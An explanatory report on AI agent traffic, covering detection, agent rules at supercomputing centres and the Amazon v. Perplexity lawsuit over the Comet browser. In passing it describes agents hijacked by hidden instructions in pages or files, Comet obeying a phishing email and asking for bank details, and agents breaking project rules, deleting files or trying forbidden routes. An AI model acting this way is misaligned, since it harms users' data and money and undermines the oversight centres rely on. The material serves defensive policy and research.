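# Responding to AI agent traffic: acceptable-use rules, audit and intervention rights, and technical detection

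## What AI agent traffic is and why it is hard to tell apart

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions and tools carry them out. The model receives information, such as the text of a web page or the output of a command, and picks an action. A tool performs the action and returns the result to the model, which then picks the next one. Agent traffic consists of the requests, commands and logins that an agent produces on other people's systems, such as a website, a network or a shared computer. This traffic is hard to classify because it comes from software, but the software often works through a real browser or user account, on behalf of a person who could have done the same thing by hand.

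Most cases involve three parties. The account holder is the person whose login or credentials the agent uses. The provider is the company that makes or hosts the agent or its model. The receiving organisation owns the website, network or computers that the traffic reaches. When a traveller has ChatGPT book a flight, the traveller is the account holder, OpenAI is the provider and the airline is the receiving organisation. The roles can overlap, as when a company whose engineers run agents on its own servers is both the receiving organisation and the provider's customer. Someone who installs an open-source agent may deal only with the company that hosts the model. An airline or shop normally has an agreement with the account holder but not with the provider, which limits whom it can ask for an explanation.

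### The kinds of agent traffic

*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) divides what a web server can learn about a visitor into network, HTTP and browser layers. The network layer provides the visitor's IP address and the opening message of the encrypted connection, whose structure depends on the visitor's software. The HTTP request includes a user agent string, a line of text in which the browser or program identifies itself. If the visitor's software runs JavaScript, the page can also read the screen size, fonts and plugins, and record clicks and keystrokes. If the visitor logs in, the server can also link the visit to an account. Agents differ mostly in how many of these layers they share with an ordinary user.

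Page fetchers share the fewest of these traits. When someone asks a chatbot a question that needs current information, the fetcher requests a page and passes the text to the model. OpenAI's fetcher is called ChatGPT-User and Perplexity's is called Perplexity-User. The receiving organisation typically gets a request for raw HTML with a declared name and no login, from an address that it can often check against a list the provider publishes. Training crawlers such as OpenAI's GPTBot look similar in a server log, but they collect pages in bulk with no user waiting and no language model choosing the next step, so they are AI-related bots and not agents. Anyone can send a request under any of these names. According to HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026), a significant portion of the requests using the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots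 came from infrastructure that those companies do not run.

A browsing agent operates a full web browser. In the usual design, described in *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), the model receives the page's underlying structure, a screenshot or both, and responds with a tool call, such as a click or text to type, which automation software performs in the browser. In the cloud version, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, the browser runs on rented or provider-owned servers, so the website receives traffic from a data centre, where few human visitors browse from. The browser name is less useful for detection, because many of these agents use a version of Chromium, the open-source base of Google's Chrome, and send the same generic browser identifier as millions of people. If the account holder has logged in through the cloud browser, the site also receives a valid login from a place the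 account holder has never been, as it might if someone had stolen the password. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that AI requests to login pages rose eightfold in six months.

Other browsing agents run inside the user's own browser, either as an extension, like Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, or as a complete browser with an agent built in, like OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas. The language model usually runs on the provider's servers, but the browser communicates with it over a separate connection that the website can't observe. The website receives requests from the user's machine, over the user's home or office connection, with cookies from a login that the user may have made in person days before. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither the network address nor the browser name can distinguish such an agent from a human. Websites can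 still examine finer traits, mainly how the agent types, scrolls and moves the pointer.

A person and an agent can also share a single visit. Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of more than a fifth of the web, runs a script called Precursor that tracks a visitor's behaviour throughout a session. Using Precursor data, Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that behaviour often shifts from human to agent and back. For example, a shopper might browse a store and then leave the checkout to an AI assistant. A site that labels that whole session "human" or "agent" will be wrong about part of it.

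Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, edit files and run commands. This affects nobody else on a developer's own laptop, but it becomes agent traffic on a shared computer, such as a university's computing cluster or a company's build server. The account holder logs in with a password or key and starts the agent in that session, and the operating system treats the agent as one more program belonging to that person. The agent can read whatever the person can read, and its commands appear in the logs under the person's user name. An administrator may still find the agent's program in the list of running processes, but not if the agent runs on the laptop and sends its commands through the account holder's remote login. The shared machine then receives ordinary commands (list a directory, search a file, start a test) from the usual address. Counts of web traffic don't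 include this activity. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 websites, describes coding agents only as software that fetches documentation and other resources.

Agent traffic is hard to tell apart from human traffic for the same reason in the browser and on the command line. A login system checks credentials but cannot tell who, or what, is using them. An agent that runs on the user's machine uses that machine's address and the user's credentials, which receiving organisations have mostly relied on to recognise people.

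Any of the software above can serve an attacker, so attacking agents are not a separate technical class. HUMAN Security's researchers examined traffic from installations of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, whose control gateways were open to the public internet. Much of it was routine automation, but some agents were faking visits from social media to simulate popularity, and others were rapidly guessing the names of hidden directories on web applications, a common way of looking for an entrance. The researchers also documented malware that steals access keys and identity data from OpenClaw installations, which a thief can use to pose as somebody else's agent. An agent can also carry out an attack when its owner is not hostile, because a malicious web page can contain instructions that the model follows as if they came from its user. A hijacked agent is an authorised agent that hostile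 content has redirected to another purpose in this way. Its credentials stay valid and its account, address and software are unchanged, so only its conduct is different.

### How much agent traffic there is

Published figures differ by a factor of more than two hundred, mainly because they count different things. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) comes closest to counting agents alone, meaning assistants that drive a real browser on a person's behalf. Packer's firm sells a detection service, which classed 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors as AI agents and 44% as bots in the 30 days to 28 November 2026. Excluding the bots, about one visitor in 300 was an agent. The service has only a few dozen customers, who probably signed up because they had trouble with bots. It can count only the agents it recognises, and it counted any local agent that passed for a human as a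 human, so the true share may well be higher.

A rough cross-check is consistent with this. Microsoft Clarity, a web analytics service, studied 5.2 million agent sessions across 230,511 sites and apps. Packer calculates that this averages about 23 sessions per site or app, or less than one a day. Clarity looked only for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and its data end in early September.

The much larger numbers in the news describe all automated traffic. Bots made 57.5% of webpage requests on Cloudflare's network in June 2026, according to *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026), but that includes search engines, training crawlers and monitoring tools. SiliconANGLE (2026) nevertheless presented an almost identical Cloudflare figure as the share of "agentic bots", and *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Cloudflare's Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, uses "agent traffic"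 for everything that is not human. The percentage also depends on which requests are counted. Bots made 35.49% of all web requests, not just requests for pages, in the third quarter of 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots* (2026), which also uses Cloudflare's data.

Growth rates can also be misleading because agent traffic started from a very low base. HUMAN Security measured a 7,851% rise in agent traffic during 2025, but that December agents still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic, which is only part of all automated traffic.

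### Four questions that are easy to confuse

An organisation that notices unusual incoming traffic may want to know whether it is automated, whose agent sent it, whether it is allowed, and whether it is harmful. These are separate questions, but people often treat an answer to one as an answer to all four.

Suppose a woman tells the agent in her browser to buy her a concert ticket the moment sales open. The ticket seller sees the form filled in faster than anyone can type and correctly concludes that software is doing it. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a page of data from a fraud-prevention company, describes agents that already fill the cart, enter the shipping and payment details and check out. Such purchases are still unusual, and agents made less than 1% of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday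 by Storm* (2026).

So the purchase is automated. The login identifies the woman's account, but not which company's agent is being used or whether she or someone else with her password started it. Even if she confirms that the agent is hers, the seller's terms may forbid automated purchases. She would then have broken a rule, although she is paying full price for one seat that she plans to use. If the terms permit agents, a tout could run the same software through forty accounts, keep each one under the limit per customer, and resell the best seats at three times the price. Every purchase would follow the rules, but other fans would be worse off. A thief who types in a stolen card number by hand does obvious harm without any automation.

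HUMAN Security makes the same point about shopping agents and fraud operations, which both move quickly from product page to checkout: "The behavior is the same. The intent is not." In its data, the rates of benign and malicious automation are within half of one percent of each other. If that is right, an automated session is about as likely to be malicious as benign. The company sells tools for judging intent, and its customers are organisations that wanted protection, so the balance may be different elsewhere.

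Knowing who owns an agent also does not show whether its next action will be harmful. Lee and Elmore distinguish risk, which is how likely a particular action is to do harm, from trust, which a visitor builds up over time through reputation. An agent with an excellent record may still do harm if it has just read a hostile web page, and an unknown agent may only be reading a timetable.

### Rules, rights and technical means

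An acceptable-use rule is a condition of access that says what account holders and their software may do. For example, a computing cluster might let its members run coding agents but hold them responsible for every command. For such a rule to work, the account holder must have accepted it and be reachable by the organisation, the wording must plainly cover software acting for a person, and there must be some consequence for breaking it. A rule can sometimes work without anyone recognising an agent. A limit of four tickets per customer, for instance, applies whether a person or a program buys them. Acceptable-use rules are much less effective against strangers who have no account.

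An audit right is an agreed power to inspect records of what an account, agent or supplier did. It is of little use unless someone kept those records and they link specific actions to a specific run of the agent. Different parties may also hold different parts of the record. For example, a ticket seller has a log of clicks, but the instruction that led to them is on the user's machine or with the provider. An audit right against the account holder alone may therefore reveal only part of what happened.

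Some situations require action before an audit can be completed. An intervention right is an agreed power to slow, suspend or end activity without first proving who or what is behind it. The organisation has to secure this right in advance and state what triggers it, preferably in terms of conduct, such as a number of requests per minute. It also needs a working technical control, someone with the authority to use it, and a quick way to restore access if the suspicion proves wrong.

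Self-identification means that an agent declares what it is, through a name in the request or a cryptographic signature. Web Bot Auth, an emerging signature scheme, has the agent sign part of its requests, which makes the identity much harder to forge than a line of text. It works only if the provider adopts it and the receiving organisation checks the signatures. Wang and colleagues point out that malicious operators can omit the declaration and well-meaning ones may not make it consistently. A valid signature identifies the software or its operator, but doesn't show what the user asked for.

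Detection means trying to recognise an agent from its technical or behavioural traits, without its cooperation. Many websites barely try. Rijo reports that when DataDome, a bot-protection company, sent ten automated test visitors to each of 21,491 sites, 65.3% of the sites let all ten through. Detection depends on traits that differ between agents and people and keep differing as agents improve. It also depends on a low rate of false positives, which are humans or permitted agents wrongly flagged as something to stop. Because agents are scarce, that rate has to be very low. If one non-bot visitor in 300 is an agent, a detector that misjudges one human in a hundred will flag about three people for every agent on the site.

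## Writing acceptable-use rules for people who run agents

University supercomputing centres are a good place to study acceptable-use rules for agents. Their users have named accounts, work under the centre's terms and can lose access for breaking them. Coding agents are also common there. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* that nearly a fifth of the users they observed on Harvard's research cluster ran coding agents.

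A supercomputer, or cluster, consists of many linked computers that researchers share. Users log in to a login node, where they edit files and prepare work, and then ask a scheduler, often Slurm, to run jobs on the compute nodes. Each project has a budget of computing time, called an allocation. Everyone shares the login nodes, the scheduler and the file storage, so one careless program can slow down work for hundreds of people.

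Computing centres disagree about whether to allow agents. In *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?*, a message to a mailing list for cluster specialists, Clapham (2026) described the field as split between giving agents completely separate access, refusing them, and "advancing with hope as a strategy".

### The Arizona policy clause by clause

The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* is strict and unusually detailed. It first makes account holders responsible for every command, job, file operation and network connection made with their credentials, even if an AI tool initiated or recommended it. They must also stay aware of what the agent is doing and keep enough control over it to comply with the centre's other rules.

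More permissive centres also hold users accountable for what their agents do. Purdue University's computing centre, RCAC, states in its *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* that users are accountable for an agent's actions "exactly as if you had typed it yourself". The Center for High Throughput Computing (CHTC) at the University of Wisconsin–Madison warns users that "The agent did it" is no excuse. The University of Vermont (UVM) applies the same principle across the whole university in its *Agentic AI Guidance*, which also covers office documents and online services.

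Holding account holders responsible for their agents is practical because they choose the agent, its task and its permissions, and have already agreed to the centre's terms. The hard case is a hijacked agent. Harvard FASRC's *AI Agents on the FASRC Clusters* holds the account holder responsible for data that an agent loses or leaks, even if the agent followed malicious instructions hidden in a file. A researcher who only asked for a summary of some documentation could therefore be responsible for a leak, though a centre can take the hijacking into account when it decides on a penalty.

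Arizona defines agentic AI as any AI application or model that can act on the system for a user, for example by running commands, changing files, submitting or cancelling jobs, installing software or directing other agents. Training a neural network on the cluster doesn't count, and neither does running a language model that only answers questions. The same language model comes under the agent rules once someone gives it the ability to run commands.

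The policy bans autonomous AI workflows rather than all agents. In these workflows, an agent may act repeatedly "without individual human approval" until it reaches a goal, condition or threshold that the user has set. Examples include an agent that changes code, runs it, evaluates the result and starts again, and one that resubmits jobs based on earlier results. The University of Arizona's shorter web page, *Agentic AI*, permits agents to execute commands with explicit user review and approval, but prohibits them from submitting or operating jobs independently.

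The policy also does not count safeguards as human oversight if they exist only in prompts or agent instructions, so a researcher can't satisfy it by telling the agent to submit no more than ten jobs or to ask before deleting anything.

Research on coding agents supports this clause. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,541 sets of code changes that agents made in 268 software projects. Each project had a context file of standing instructions, which the agent loads when a session starts. The researchers used scripts to check compliance with individual instructions. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others almost never. In the benchmark from *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), an average of 22.6 project policies applied to each run, and agents broke an average of 7.7. Agents that were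 given the policies still broke an average of 6.6.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in 56 of 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 28 of the reports, the instruction had dropped out of the model's context when the software condensed a long session. Long unattended runs are especially prone to this failure because nobody is there to repeat the instruction. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents disobey.

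*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) offers some evidence that agents seldom try to cross boundaries. Dhuri gave three coding agents tasks that tempted them to do so, for example by using a forbidden route after being refused on a permitted one. A filter outside the agents' control blocked and recorded forbidden requests. Agents tried to cross a boundary in only 5 of the 90 runs behind the filter, 3 without a file of rules and 2 with one. These numbers are too small to show whether the file helped, but the filter blocked every attempt.

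The policy bars agents from creating sustained or computationally heavy workloads on login nodes, even under supervision. It also bars them from having unsupervised authority to delete files, change permissions, create processes rapidly, submit large numbers of jobs or send out restricted data. This second limit applies even without a repeating loop, because a single unsupervised deletion can cause damage. Researchers must also avoid exposing passwords and keys to agents unnecessarily, and must help investigate incidents. The centre may stop suspicious activity before it knows what the user intended.

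### Centres that permit agents under conditions

Purdue RCAC's *Agentic AI at RCAC* describes the centre's approach as "proactive engagement, not prohibition". The advice in the centre's *Best Practices & Limitations* depends on how serious a mistake would be. An agent may work fairly freely on research tasks such as writing analysis code, where errors are usually minor and appear quickly. For operations such as moving data or changing permissions, the user should review every command. Substantial computations must go through the scheduler with an explicit time limit, so that a job the agent loses track of will eventually stop.

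Aalto University in Finland encourages responsible use in *AI Agents on HPC*, which asks researchers to tell staff which agent they use and how, and directs coding tools to a dedicated login server. It also offers instructions that users can copy into their agents, such as to ask before submitting jobs and to wait at least 15 seconds between checks of the job queue.

The maintainers of LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, adapted Aalto's page. Their draft *AI agent guide* bans tools that check the queue at intervals of seconds rather than minutes, so an agent that obeyed Aalto's 15-second minimum could still break LUMI's rule. The draft also treats an outside party starting work under a user's account as credential sharing, so an agent may send commands to LUMI from the researcher's own laptop but not from a company's server. This rule depends on who controls the machine, which the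 researcher can check before starting.

Centres can't simply copy one another's rules, because the same safeguard may not work everywhere. LUMI tells users to run agents in a container, a packaged environment that can restrict which files a program sees, and Aalto links to a tool that runs them in one. Purdue warns that its own containers don't isolate agents this way, because they start with the user's real home directory and working storage attached and writable.

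CHTC lets agents help prepare and troubleshoot jobs, but users must review commands and may not leave an agent unattended for long periods. It recommends instruction files but warns, much as Arizona does, that they do not replace review.

Other research centres differ mainly over when an agent needs approval and where it can run. *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR), tells users not to use the mode in which an agent runs commands without asking, but allows light use on login nodes. Clemson University's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* bars agents from login nodes and requires users to start them inside a compute-node allocation. NERSC, a US national supercomputing centre, recommends limiting the session so that the agent can edit files within one working directory but has to ask before changing anything outside it.

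USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* describes a more technical approach. The University of Southern California centre has installed settings that Claude Code and Codex load automatically, including a check that runs before each shell or file action. Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre, comes closest to a ban. It prohibits using any AI tool on its cluster that sends prompts or data to outside servers, which rules out the usual coding agents.

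| Centre | Ban or permit | Approval | Where agents may run | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Arizona | Bans autonomous workflows, permits supervised agents | Each consequential command | No sustained or heavy work on login nodes | Avoid unnecessary exposure to agents |
| Purdue RCAC | Permits | Destructive actions; advice to review all operations | Light work on login nodes, the rest through Slurm | None in prompts or in files given to the agent |
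| Aalto University | Permits and encourages | Suggested for jobs, deletions and permission changes | Dedicated login server | Agent should never read them |
| LUMI (draft) | Permits | Active monitoring, no general approval rule | In a container; heavy work on compute nodes | No outside service may start work |
| CHTC | Permits | Review commands before they run | Light work on the login machine | User answers for any exposure |
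| NCAR | Permits | Each command | Light work on login nodes | No agents in directories that hold keys |
| Clemson University | Permits | Review each action before approving it | Compute nodes only | Protect saved logins like passwords |
| NERSC | Permits | When the agent crosses the session's boundary | Login nodes for small programs | None in prompts to outside services |
| USC CARC | Permits, with installed controls | Jobs and other actions with wider effects | Login nodes, with heavy work blocked | Settings block private login keys |
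| Fred Hutch | Bans tools that contact outside AI services | A person submits the jobs | Only models that run offline or approved internal services | No specific rule for agents |

### A worked case: the overnight loop

Suppose a doctoral student starts a coding agent on a cluster's login node at ten in the evening to improve a model that predicts crop yields. The agent edits the training code, submits a job, reads the result and repeats the cycle until she returns in the morning. Researchers already work this way. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent running for two days, in which it ran 700 experiments and found 20 ways to speed up the training of a small language model.

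Arizona prohibits the student's loop, which matches several of its examples of an autonomous workflow. Setting a strict limit on the number of jobs in the prompt wouldn't make the loop acceptable. She could comply by approving each consequential action herself, but the agent would have to wait while she slept. A conventional program that chose the next settings by a fixed formula could put the same load on the cluster, but it would probably count as ordinary machine learning. The university says it treats agents differently because their behaviour is less predictable and harder to reconstruct after an incident.

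Purdue would let the agent revise the analysis code but advises against unattended job submission, because a loop that keeps resubmitting a failing job can use up an allocation in hours. The advice appears under best practices, so the student would less clearly have broken a rule than at Arizona. Purdue accepts some delegation when the user is present. In a demonstration in *Hello Computer* (Lentner, 2026), a user asks an agent to run a simulation and chooses the node type, and the agent submits the job, waits for it and analyses the output.

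Aalto's suggested instructions would make the agent ask before submitting each job. But they are a template, and a student who removed that line would mainly be ignoring advice to monitor her agent and not to rely on long unsupervised sessions on the login node. LUMI gives similar advice. Its firmer rules would allow the loop if the agent checked the queue every few minutes and ran on a machine the student controlled, but would prohibit it if a provider's cloud service started the jobs. CHTC bans long unattended runs, which would surely include a ten-hour run.

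At USC, the installed settings would interrupt the loop at the first job submission, where the agent would ask for confirmation and wait until morning. Fred Hutch recommends that AI write a workflow file and a person review it before it uses shared resources. The student could use an approved tool to prepare a fixed series of experiments in the evening, then run them overnight. The agent couldn't devise new experiments during the night, but she would know in advance what was going to run.

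### Where the rules fail

The centres' policy pages give no figures for how many users comply. Evidence from other workplaces suggests that many people don't know the rules. In the software organisation studied in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), 41 of 65 respondents weren't aware of any AI policy, 18 were unclear about its details and only 6 said they knew and followed it. The survey didn't establish whether a relevant policy existed.

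Knowing the rules doesn't guarantee compliance either. Bischof (2026), in *Knowing the Rules Is Not Enough*, surveyed 151 students at a German university. More than half were unsure whether their use of AI complied with the regulations, and awareness of the regulations was only weakly to moderately associated with what students did. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. These surveys cover AI use in general. Cluster users may be better informed, since they need some training to use the system.

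Agents may not read the rules either. Purdue puts a file on each cluster to tell agents about the system and its policies. According to Purdue RCAC's *Shared Context*, none of the supported agents loads this file automatically, and users must connect it separately on every cluster. So a user who has never looked at the documentation is probably running an agent that hasn't loaded the file.

Another weakness of approval is that people stop paying attention. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the company also ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers were shown a clearly dangerous command partway through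 a coding session. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The result is a serious problem for policies that rely on approving each action, although the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts. People seem to review larger decisions more thoroughly. In the same data, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A centre might therefore get better oversight by requiring approval for a plan, with a maximum number of jobs and hours, than by requiring it for every command within the plan.

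Product defaults are also moving away from human approval. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans have started in auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews each action and blocks those it judges risky. A researcher who keeps the default may break NCAR's rule without choosing to. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did, but it would not meet Arizona's requirement of individual human approval. Its success rate also doesn't make it an adequate replacement for human approval on a cluster. Anthropic designed it to stop destructive or irreversible actions and those aimed outside the user's environment, and a wasteful job or a rapid series of queue checks may be none of these.

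The line between an assistant and an agent is also hard to apply. Under Arizona's policy, a coding assistant becomes agentic when it may "independently execute commands", but the same program can work either way. Claude Code users, for example, can change permission modes with a keyboard shortcut. Users can also approve whole categories of commands in advance. Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had approved an interpreter such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. It is unclear whether a researcher who did this weeks ago has individually approved the commands the agent runs today. The ban on repeated unapproved actions, read literally, could even cover an agent that searches three directories for a file.

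A centre can't reliably enforce a ban that depends on recognising agents. Zheng and colleagues point out that agents use the same shell, file system and scheduler as people. On Harvard's cluster, they saw agents running computations on login nodes and production work in a queue meant for tests. Installed settings help only with the software they govern, and USC CARC acknowledges that users can install their own copy of an agent. It recommends network and credential controls for a firm boundary.

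### What a rule can do without detection

A rule that a centre can't enforce in advance still settles who is responsible afterwards. If an agent deletes a shared directory, the account holder can't avoid responsibility by saying the software acted on its own. The centre only has to connect the deletion to the account. It doesn't need to prove that an agent was involved, which would often be difficult.

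The rule also gives the centre grounds to act, especially if it describes conduct that administrators can observe. LUMI has temporarily blocked users whose tools overloaded its scheduler or other services until they could show that they had fixed the problem. This approach works for both badly written scripts and agents, as do limits on queue checks, job numbers and login-node load. A requirement to supervise an agent is harder to verify, because the centre can't see whether the student was reading the prompts. It is mainly useful for establishing fault after something has gone wrong.

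Holding a user responsible for the damage an agent causes, for example by suspending their account, does little for the people harmed because it does not restore their files. In 40% of the incidents with a known outcome that Zhong and colleagues analysed, the owner could not fully recover the data. Aalto tells researchers to use version control or make backups before and during agent sessions because the cluster's working storage is not backed up.

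## Enforcing a website's rules against agents

A public website has less control over its visitors than a computing centre has over its users, because many visitors have no account and the company that makes a visitor's browsing agent usually has no agreement with the website. The website can still publish rules, send demands, close accounts and sue, but these measures affect different people.

### Whom each measure binds

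Terms of service are a contract between the website and the people who accept them, usually by opening an account or placing an order. They apply to an agent only through the customer who runs it. The agent's provider doesn't become a party just because its software filled in the order form, although the terms may bind the provider if its own staff opened accounts.

A robots.txt file is a public text file in which a website tells named automated visitors which pages to stay out of. The file is a request, so it works only if a crawler fetches it, looks for its own name and chooses to comply. Digiday reports that Amazon added bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral to the list in its robots.txt file, which already covered Anthropic, Perplexity and Google's Project Mariner agent. In November 2025, Amazon added ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's page fetcher, according to Modern Retail (2025). PPC Land's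 *Amazon blocks AI bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle* notes that Walmart and eBay had made no such changes when Modern Retail reviewed their files.

Anyone can count how many websites publish these requests by reading the files, but compliance is harder to measure. A crawler that ignores the file can also change its name, and an impostor can use a well-known one, as HUMAN Security found with the names of several AI companies' bots. A log entry showing ChatGPT-User on a forbidden page therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI disregarded the request. The requests largely fail to cover browsing agents, because many of them send the same browser identifier as Chrome, and a website couldn't name them in the file without also naming Chrome.

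A website can send a cease-and-desist letter, a formal demand to stop, to a provider or a customer. The letter doesn't create a contract, but the recipient can no longer claim ignorance, and in some cases the letter withdraws permission the recipient might otherwise have had. A website can also close a customer's account immediately, without going to court. This affects only the customer, whose business the website may want to keep, and doesn't stop visitors who never log in. A lawsuit can produce an order that binds the provider itself, but it is slow and its outcome is uncertain. The leading example is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, an AI search company.

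### The dispute over Comet

Perplexity's Comet browser runs on the user's own machine and includes an optional AI agent, which the courts call the Assistant. A user logged in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find and buy a product.

According to SiliconANGLE (2025), Amazon reportedly asked Perplexity to stop using its agents about a year before the lawsuit, and Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet. According to a chronology from HaystackID, a company that handles legal evidence, Amazon raised the matter twice with Perplexity's chief executive in September 2025 and sent a cease-and-desist letter on 31 October.

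Amazon mainly demanded that the Assistant identify itself. Perplexity could have used Comet's user agent string to show when the Assistant was active, but Amazon alleged that Comet presented itself as ordinary Google Chrome. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon also said that it could block the Assistant if Perplexity identified it this way.

Amazon sued Perplexity over its Comet browser in a federal court in California on 4 November 2025. Amazon compared Comet to a burglar who uses code instead of a lockpick. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying.

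Amazon's strongest argument is about security. An agent inside a customer's account can read order histories and spend money, and a malicious web page may be able to hijack it. In its letter, Amazon (2025) cited security tests in which Comet read an obvious phishing email, visited the malicious website and asked the user for bank login details without any warning. A shop that knows when an agent is in control could ask for an extra confirmation before a large purchase. Amazon also argued that Comet's assistant made shopping worse by bypassing features that help customers choose a suitable product.

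Perplexity argued that the user had chosen the tool and was entitled to use it in her own account. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), it compared the Assistant to browser features that fill in an address or card number. Perplexity also questioned Amazon's motives, telling the appeals court that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). SiliconANGLE suggested that tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue might be at stake, since targeted advertising doesn't work when no human is looking at the page.

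A shop can profit from a rule that also protects its customers, so a commercial motive doesn't refute the security argument. The motive is still a reason to ask whether the rule is stricter than security requires. Security might justify extra checks on agents that identify themselves, but Amazon also wants the right to refuse those agents altogether.

### The injunction and *Power Ventures*

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, which carries criminal penalties and also allows victims to sue. The law firm Cooley's alert *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* lists what a claimant must show. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, and obtained information from it. There must also be at least $5,000 in losses within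 a year. Protected computers include any computer used in interstate commerce, which covers practically every commercial web server. Amazon brought a parallel claim under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA).

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity to enter customers' accounts, even if the customers had.

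This follows the approach of *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States. Power Ventures ran a service that brought together a person's social media accounts, and it accessed Facebook with its users' consent. The Ninth Circuit held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even when users have consented to it, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. On this view, a customer can't give a company permission that Amazon has expressly withdrawn. Amazon's letters to Perplexity therefore mattered, and Judge Chesney referred to them, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

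The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems, or using any accounts for that purpose, and ordered it to destroy the Amazon data it had obtained this way. Judge Chesney refused to suspend the order for the whole appeal but gave Perplexity seven days to ask the Ninth Circuit for a stay. According to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity's AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026), two appeals judges then granted one. They acted before the seven days ran out, so the injunction never took effect.

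At the June hearing, one judge worried that upholding the injunction under a law written decades before such tools existed could have "unintended consequences" (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*).

### Who "accesses" the computer

On 4 August 2026, a unanimous three-judge panel vacated (cancelled) the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion focuses on whether Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers at all. If it did not, its lack of permission does not matter under the CFAA.

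The statute applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the court read this word to mean a person, which in law includes a company. The court described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so only the user and Perplexity could count as accessing the computer.

To choose between them, the court turned to *Van Buren v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. It then traced how the Assistant works. When a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to go next. The user's browser carries out those instructions by communicating with Amazon. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the user enters Amazon's system, with the Assistant's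 help, and that Perplexity does not.

Amazon had argued that the Assistant's actions belonged to Perplexity because Perplexity's servers directed them. The court gave more weight to which machine makes the connection than to who chooses the steps. This has some intuitive appeal, because if a customer walks round a shop while a friend directs him by phone, only the customer has entered the shop. But the comparison is imperfect, because the Assistant carries out the instructions itself and the user may be in another room. Perplexity's servers may choose every step after the initial request.

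The court also had to explain why *Power Ventures* did not decide the outcome. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, the earlier decision dealt mainly with authorisation and assumed without much discussion that Power Ventures had accessed Facebook. Power Ventures' own systems had also caused messages to be sent on Facebook's website. The court contrasted this with *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a lower-court case about a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to the user. It acknowledged that the Assistant does more than that extension, but neither company's servers communicated directly with the platform's.

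The court also favoured Perplexity under the rule of lenity, which resolves real ambiguity in a criminal statute against liability. The judges thought Amazon's interpretation would take the CFAA far from its purpose of preventing hacking and might make ordinary users criminals for helping Perplexity gain access.

The California claim failed for similar reasons. The CDAFA defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer, but the court held that liability still depends on which person accessed the computer or caused the access. Arguably, Perplexity causes input to Amazon's servers whenever it tells the Assistant what to click, so this part of the reasoning seems less secure than the federal part.

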